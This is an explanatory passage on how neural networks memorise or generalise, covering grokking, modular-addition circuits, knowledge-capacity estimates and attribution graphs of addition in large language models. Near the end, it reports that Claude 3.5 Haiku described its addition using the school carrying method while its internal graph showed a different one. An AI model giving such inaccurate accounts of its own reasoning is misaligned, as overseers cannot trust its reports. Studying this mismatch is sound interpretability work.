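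A toy model from the AI company Anthropic shows what such a change can look like inside a network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, nearly all zero, into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. The two numbers can serve as coordinates, so one can plot what the network has learned. After training on a few examples, each example sat at its own corner of a regular polygon. The network had a feature for each example, but no orderly arrangement of the 10,000 inputs. After training on many examples, five of the inputs formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. For numbers of examples in between, the plot was disordered, and the loss on new examples rose and then fell, as in double descent.

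Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the effect. Jermyn also tested whether the change came when the network ran out of room for single examples. If so, a stronger penalty on large weights should have left less room and brought the change forward, but it made no difference. General features appeared once the training set contained each input about ten times. Repetition therefore mattered more than lack of space in this toy model, which suggests that the explanation Morris and colleagues give for larger models may be incomplete. When Jermyn included one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network learned four general features and still stored the repeated example whole.

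### What fits in a trillion parameters

At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.24 bits per token. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text holds about 0.002 bits per token.

Fifteen trillion tokens of English take up about 60 terabytes, at four characters a token. Compression helps, but even a good language model needs perhaps two or three bits to encode an average token it hasn't memorised. So 450 gigabytes would be enough for about a tenth of the text, if the model stored nothing else.

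A model with a trillion parameters can't contain a verbatim copy of most of its training text. Its 16-bit weights hold 16 trillion bits in total, which is about 1.1 bits per training token even if every bit were used. This conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes from models tens of thousands of times smaller.

A trillion-parameter model can still contain a lot of its training text. If it used one per cent of its capacity for verbatim passages, at three bits a token, it would have room for 12 million passages of 1,000 tokens each. These could easily include popular texts that appear on thousands of websites. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the same model could instead hold the biographical details of about 42 billion of their invented people, five times the number of people alive. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model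 could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

The arithmetic therefore rules out a literal copy but not a lossy store like Chiang's blurry JPEG. We also can't use it to distinguish a store of facts from a patchwork of heuristics, since either would fit within the network's capacity.

### Obscure facts and the size of a model

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, larger models should know more of them, and better training methods shouldn't help much. Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI, tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) with 1,400 questions sorted into seven levels of obscurity. Many are about when a little-known institution was founded or what a little-cited computer scientist works on. (Allen-Zhu's co-author is a different Li.)

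Li estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 candidates, and $\log_2 500 \approx 9$. This estimate is high because it treats all years as equally likely. If a museum's name suggests the twentieth century, 100 candidates remain and the year takes 6.6 bits. But the model must also store which museum the year belongs to.

Li compared the scores of 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and the logarithm of a model's size accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$). Letting models reason before they answered raised the score by only 2.3 points on average, as one would expect if the answers can't be derived.

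Some models, such as Kimi K3, use only part of their weights for each token. For these models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used per token ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41), which suggests that the facts are spread over all the weights. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, warn that this gap is partly an artefact, because the numbers used per token all fall within a narrow range.

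The most interesting result concerns time. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, had found that models need fewer and fewer parameters for the same performance. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{N},$$

where $N$ is its number of parameters and $\hat N$ is the number that a reference series of models would need for the same score. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 matched one with 7 billion from the previous September. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives 3.5 months for the period from February 2023 to April 2025.

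If the same held for obscure facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by 1.29 points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. A new model of a given size knows about as many obscure facts as an old one. Li also analysed the scores that companies had published for their open models on four well-known tests:

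| Test | Questions | Models | $R^2$ with size | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster small models have improved on it.

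Li's study warrants caution. Li produced the first version in about four days with AI agents and posted it without review. That version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although Li had written that it didn't, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method couldn't yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and reports a range that extends about threefold in either direction from the estimate, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion.

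Refusals also distort the scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.6 per cent, but on one of the harder levels the newer model declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions and the older one 15 per cent. Li also dropped any question that a smaller benchmark model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours large models and probably makes the link between size and score look tighter than it is.

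The lack of progress over time is better supported. It held up in every check that Sturgeon and Chan tried, including comparisons within one company's models, and SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, shows the same thing in a small sample. But the models' training data also changed over these years. If developers have been removing obscure trivia from the training text, better storage could have gone unnoticed.

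The Densing Law's reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so most of its comparisons rely on extrapolation. Sturgeon and Chan also ask whether the gains come simply from training small models with more computing power. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of test would be hard to explain if models answered reasoning questions mainly from a store of separate answers, each taking up a fixed number of bits. Whatever models use for these questions takes up less space than it did, which could be because they learned a rule or a better set of heuristics.

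## Small networks trained on a known rule and taken apart

Researchers can find out whether a network uses a rule or a set of heuristics by working out what its weights compute. This is easiest when the network is small and they know the rule that generated its training data, as with the modulo-113 addition table.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in the blanks in tables like this one. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves didn't show that 12 follows 11. A network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it.

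Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. In fewer than 1,000 steps, it got nearly all the training questions right. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved for about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. In a table for combining permutations of five objects, when training covered 25 to 30 per cent of the cells, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on training and held-out questions tended to rise together.

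The networks never learned some of the rules. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they memorised the training answers but did not generalise to the rest of the table, even when trained on 95 per cent of it. So training can fail to find the rule behind the data even when that rule is short and exact.

### Addition on circles

Power and colleagues plotted the weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the numbers lay in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the modulo-113 addition table and reconstructed its procedure from the weights. A transformer layer consists of attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a set of neurons (512 here), each of which outputs one number.

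To add $a$ and $b$ modulo $p$, the network does the following for a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point with coordinates $\cos(2\pi ka/p)$ and $\sin(2\pi ka/p)$. With $k=1$, the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go round the circle once, like the hours on a clock. With $k=2$, they go round twice.
2. It adds the two angles. If these are $x$ and $y$, the network multiplies the coordinates and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry: $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$ and $\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$. It doesn't have to subtract $p$ from large sums, because a full turn leads back to the same point.
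3. It gives every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.
4. It adds up the scores from all the frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With $k=1$, each unit is a turn of 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9, which is the position of 2. The candidates then score as follows:

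| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but adding the second raises the right answer's lead over the next-highest score from 0.38 to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.002, so a tiny error could change the answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest scores about 2.6.

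### Evidence that the network uses this procedure

Waves in the weights could be a by-product of some other computation. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the network's output into waves of different frequencies, then removed some of them and measured the effect on the loss. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

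They also tested the connection between the neurons and the output, where the procedure needs ten quantities, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Blocking only these ten raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Since they knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back to earlier stages of training and look for them. They measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies (the restricted loss), and how well it did on its training data without them (the excluded loss). Training fell into three phases:

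- **Memorisation**, up to epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The network fitted its training data without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to epoch 9,400. The excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the key frequencies, and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss stayed flat throughout.
- **Cleanup**, up to epoch 14,000. The weights shrank sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss suddenly dropped.

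The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process, after the circuit had formed. But researchers must already know the finished circuit to use these measures, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a network would generalise.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on the same table can learn different algorithms. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the procedure above, which the researchers call the Clock. They also trained a version with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight and can't be used to multiply them. This version still learned to add, and it also put the numbers on circles.

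This network used a procedure that they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle. Seen from the centre, the midpoint is either at half the angle of $a+b$ or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives $a+b$ in both cases. The neurons can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The score for a candidate is

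$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\,\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance makes some sums harder than others. In the modulo-7 example with $k=1$, it is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are exactly at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't determine the answer. Using several circles compensates for this, since two numbers almost opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

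Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test their explanation. When they removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent. The ordinary network got 100 per cent with three circles, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The Pizza formula also accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's output, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

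The researchers then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As attention increased, networks switched abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. So even for this simple rule, a perfect score doesn't show which algorithm a network uses, and the algorithms that researchers understand best may be in the minority.

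### Hidden structure before generalisation

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that much of the rule is already in a network's weights when it has just finished memorising. This conflicts with the natural reading of grokking, in which the network memorises first and discovers the rule later.

Swaroop trained networks without attention, with a single layer of 256 neurons, on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. Each neuron has one weight for every possible value of $a$, and in most neurons these weights formed a wave that jumped between a high and a low value. The weights for $b$ and for the answers formed waves of the same frequency. Each wave also has a phase, which is how far along it starts. The phases obeyed a simple relation,

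$$\phi_{\text{out}} = \phi_a + \phi_b,$$

which is what a network needs in order to add angles.

Swaroop then read off each neuron's frequency and three phases, discarded everything else, and rebuilt the network from perfect waves. When 30 per cent of the training labels were wrong, the trained networks scored 0.40 per cent on held-out questions, below the 1 per cent expected from guessing, and the rebuilt ones scored 95.8 per cent. With correct labels, networks that had just memorised their training data scored zero, and their rebuilt versions scored 85.2 per cent. Networks rebuilt from random weights scored about 1 per cent, so the method doesn't produce right answers by itself.

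Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, found something similar in transformers. Before their networks generalised, only about 12 per cent of the strength of the waves in the output was at frequencies the finished networks did not use, compared with the roughly 78 per cent expected from random answers.

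But the rebuilt networks work partly because Swaroop knew what a solution should look like and supplied the clean waves. Swaroop also made networks from scratch, with random phases for $a$ and $b$ and the relation above imposed, and these scored 98.5 per cent. So a trained network needs little more than matching frequencies and the right relation between phases for this method to work. The method also failed on networks with a different nonlinear function, tanh, even after they had generalised, because their phases follow a slightly different relation. The memorising networks contained most of the ingredients of the algorithm, but they couldn't yet use them to answer new questions.

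These ingredients appear early because of the structure of the task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analysed a two-layer network whose weights start out small. Raising $a$ by one moves every answer along by one. When a wave moves along, only its phase changes, so each frequency can grow without mixing with the others. Within a neuron, a frequency has some strength in the weights for $a$, some in those for $b$ and some in those for the answer, and each of the three grows in proportion to the product of the other two. If all three have strength $m$ and their phases match, then

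$$\frac{dm}{dt} = Cm^2 - \lambda m,$$

where $C$ depends on the data and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The frequency grows only if $m$ is greater than $\lambda/C$, and stronger frequencies grow disproportionately faster. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency wins in each neuron, and weight decay removes neurons in which none is strong enough.

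### Why weight decay favours the compact solution

Weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. Early in training, the loss is high and its gradient outweighs this shrinking. Once the network fits its training data, the gradient almost vanishes and the shrinking has the larger effect. The trigonometric procedure uses the same weights for every example, so it can reach the same low loss with smaller weights than memorisation, which needs separate adjustments for thousands of examples. Weight decay therefore gradually moves the network towards the trigonometric procedure.

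Varma and colleagues (2023), whose study is summarised in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describe this as a competition between two circuits. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with each added example, while the circuit for the rule does not. Below a certain amount of data, memorising therefore needs smaller weights than the rule. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it trained further on too few examples, and that near the threshold some networks would generalise only partly. They confirmed both predictions by experiment.

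Wang and colleagues show what weight decay does to exceptions. They trained networks on 80 per cent of an addition table in which a tenth of the training labels were random:

| Weight decay | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | 0% right |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Nearly all right |
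| 0.001 | Training failed | Training failed | Training failed |

With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network learned the rule and stored the exceptions, as in the Rules-and-Facts model, but with a weight decay of 0.0005 it kept only the rule.

Generalisation also seems to make the weights simpler. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. They rounded its weights to four levels, cut them into small blocks and estimated the length of the shortest program that would produce each block. The total length fell sharply as the network began to generalise. Skipping the attention in layers 16 to 31 of the finished network hardly affected its accuracy. These results fit the idea that grokking is a form of compression, although an estimate from small blocks of rounded weights only crudely approximates the description length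 of the whole network.

Weight decay may not be the only thing that can do this. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between data points. They suggest it can occur in any model where both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

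### A law for the delay

Truong and colleagues turned this account into a formula for how long grokking takes. If weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction per step, the delay should depend on how far they have to shrink:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}.$$

The left side is the number of steps between memorising and generalising. The fraction on the right is the ratio of the sums of squared weights at those two times, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the sum shrinks. This rate is at least $\eta\lambda$, so doubling the weight decay should roughly halve the delay if the two sums stay the same. The law holds only up to a constant factor.

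In addition modulo 53, the sum of squares fell from 5,366 to 188 and the delay was 2,086 steps. Modulo 127, it fell from 3,207 to 428 and the delay was 585 steps. Across seven moduli, predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.91. The absolute predictions are less accurate than they look, because the paper's listed predictions correspond to a rate of 0.002 per step, but the measured rate was about 0.00145. At the measured rate, the formula gives about 2,300 steps for modulus 53, which is close to the actual delay, and 1,400 for modulus 127, which is more than twice the actual delay.

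The law also applies only within a limited range of weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.01 or less, none of 20 networks generalised within 15,000 steps. Between 0.1 and 1, all 40 did. At 2, only three of ten did, and at 5 none did, because the weights could not grow large enough to memorise the data properly. Plain gradient descent failed at a weight decay of 1, since the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had learned anything. All the successful runs used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.

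In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) did get grokking from gradient descent by using a much smaller weight decay, but they too found that it worked only within a narrow range. The delay also depended heavily on chance, so no formula based on the settings alone could have predicted it. In five runs that differed only in the random seed, four networks generalised after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised after 400,000.

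Truong and colleagues also tried a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of 20 to 40 bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. All 15 networks learned the rule, and none showed a delay between fitting the training data and generalising. The sum of squared weights ended up 1.6 to 2 times as large as it was when the networks first fitted their training data. The law requires the weights to shrink between memorising and generalising, so it correctly implies no delay here. This is a weak test because there was no memorised solution whose weights anyone could measure. The law can help estimate how long a network will take to generalise once it has memorised its data, but it doesn't explain why only some tasks lead to memorisation first.

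### Orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also predict very accurately without learning the rule that produced its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

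To find out whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A model that already used this law internally should need very few examples. The researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

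Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on heuristics specific to each task. Their result is evidence that the model did not learn a single law of gravity, but it could still contain a different compact algorithm. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse. Kepler could predict such orbits before anyone knew the law of gravity, and a network could do the same by fitting an ellipse to the positions so far and continuing along it, without computing forces.

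The force test may also have been unfairly hard. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, and the model received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of that. The model therefore had little evidence of the planets' masses, while the comparison model received them directly. But the lack of evidence about mass can't fully explain the result, since three of the five formulas also left out the distance between planet and star, which could be calculated from the positions.

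Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. They trained models on lists of moves, and the models' top predictions were legal about 90 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned a model to output the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The model had tracked enough of the board to choose the next move, which was all its original training required.

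### From exact rules to natural data

The long delay comes mostly from the experimental set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it usually appears. They explain grokking by the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large size, but loss on new data is low only within a middle range. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can switch grokking on or off by controlling the initial size of the weights. Nanda and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test loss disappeared when they used enough data. So there is no reason to expect a large language model to memorise all of its training text and then suddenly generalise. A rare task within its data can still show such a delay, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

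The gradual build-up of a circuit is more likely to carry over to larger models, because it doesn't depend on a long delay. A model that fails every question on some task could already contain most of what it needs. But researchers found this build-up in small networks because they knew the rule and could recognise its parts. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for one circuit in one small network, and larger models contain many circuits for harder tasks.

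Cleanup, in which a network discards what it memorised, is probably the finding that carries over least to language models. Every answer in the addition table follows from the rule, so a network loses nothing by discarding the memorised ones. But a language model has to keep facts that don't follow from a rule, such as capital cities and irregular plurals. Wang and colleagues' networks kept their exceptions at one level of weight decay and lost them at only five times that level. In natural text, many such exceptions would be facts worth knowing.

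Arithmetic with arbitrary symbols also offers few shortcuts. A network can't use ordinary addition for small numbers until it has learned the order of the symbols. Text is full of shortcuts, and so were the orbits, where continuing an ellipse was enough. A model trained on such data could do very well with a collection of heuristics, even where an exact rule exists.

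## How large language models add numbers and recall facts

Most large language models learn to add from ordinary text, even though they aren't built specifically for it. Researchers who have looked inside them disagree about the method they learn. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a version of the Clock, the procedure that some small networks use for modular addition. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement isn't just about different models.

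### Swapping and removing activations

For every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J), and the attention and neurons in each layer add to these numbers. The model chooses the next token from the last token's list. In "226 − 68 =", the last token is the equals sign, so everything the answer depends on has to reach that token's list. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it must produce 158 as one token, without writing down any steps.

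Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights are the same for all inputs. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", then repeat the first run with one component's activations copied from the second. If the output moves from 158 towards 38, that component matters to the answer. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts.

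Ablation can also show whether a small part of the model is enough. Nikankin and colleagues kept a chosen circuit, replaced everything else with averages, and calculated

$$F = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the raw score the model gives the right answer, divided by the highest raw score it gives any token, and $s_{\text{none}}$ is the value of $s$ with every component averaged. For the full model $s$ is 1, because they used only problems it gets right. Their circuit for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, reached an average $F$ of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This does not mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of problems right, because $F$ is still close to 1 when a wrong answer scores slightly higher than the right one.

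### A bag of heuristics

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token. From about layer 16 of 32, the neurons at that token produce the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for a high $F$.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for all pairs of numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but several can do so together. For example, if one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those of even answers, and a third those of answers that leave 3 when divided by 5, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by all three.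 A fourth neuron for the range from 140 to 160 would leave only 158.

A program matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern from 95 per cent to an average of 66 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more. Removing 25 such neurons per layer from Pythia-6.9B left it with almost no correct answers.

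Nikankin and colleagues looked at published copies of Pythia from different stages of training. They found that the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign that the model had used a different method earlier.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" also argues that a real algorithm would work on every problem, while Llama 3 8B makes mistakes. But the problems the model got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than those it got right, and the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker. An exact procedure running on imprecise numbers could fail in the same way, so the mistakes don't rule out an algorithm.

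### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent numbers. They ran GPT-J on every number from 0 to 360 and found waves in its activations that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because we count in tens, and a straight line for the number's size. A number $a$ then becomes

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

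where $C$ is a matrix that spreads these nine quantities over the model's 4,096 numbers. With a single period, this is a spiral that goes round a circle while it moves along a line.

To add on a helix, a model can add angles, as in the Clock. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
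| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° (a full turn) | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight line separates 95 from 195. The circle of 100 would be enough to give the last two digits if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle of 10, which makes the last digit easier to read.

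Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then swapped in the activations for the right one. This raised the right answer's raw score by up to 8.34. Swapping in only the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a purely statistical summary of the same size. The statistical summary did better than the helix for integer division and multiplication by 1.5, so the helix isn't a complete description of how GPT-J represents numbers.

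They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. One per cent of the neurons were enough to get 80 per cent of the problems right. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with formulas made of linear and periodic terms, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance.

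Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step, which is how the neurons turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. They suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but networks can add angles in other ways, as in the Pizza algorithm. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

The two accounts can describe the same neuron. If a neuron's input is a wave that repeats every 10 numbers and the neuron is active only near the crest, it will respond to sums ending in, say, 4, 5 or 6. On a plot, this looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. With a period of 100, the neuron would instead appear to respond to a range of sums. The remaining dispute is whether these neurons work together to build one representation of the sum. The patching results suggest that they do in GPT-J.

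### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic therefore replace them with features, artificial neurons that more often have one recognisable meaning. They use these to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt:

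1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, they used up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any one token.
2. They run this replacement on a prompt, take the attention from the original model as given, and add a correction for whatever the features miss. The output then matches the original exactly.
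3. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can calculate every contribution.
4. They drop the weakest parts of the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. They label and group the remaining features by hand, then test the graph by changing those features in the original model.

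In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show the graph for "calc: 36+59=", which has two main parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates another for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is Haiku's answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate of size already accounts for it.

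The middle step, in which a feature recognises a combination such as 6 and 9, is mathematically necessary. Each number contributes separately to a neuron's input, and the contributions add up, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If a neuron is active when its input is positive and responds to both sums that make 5, it must also respond to at least one of the other two. So no neuron can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model first needs neurons for narrower combinations.

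Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the last-digit feature of 36, Haiku's answer became 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit, while its estimate of the sum's size hardly changed. Suppressing the last-digit feature of 59 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, so the graph doesn't capture everything.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one. Training on people's explanations can teach a model to write such an explanation whether or not it matches the model's internal calculation.

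The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises, such as in a table of astronomical measurements where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. Another example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year as 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature there with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The text contains no sum, so a memorised list of sums would not explain this.

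### Separate digits in Llama 3

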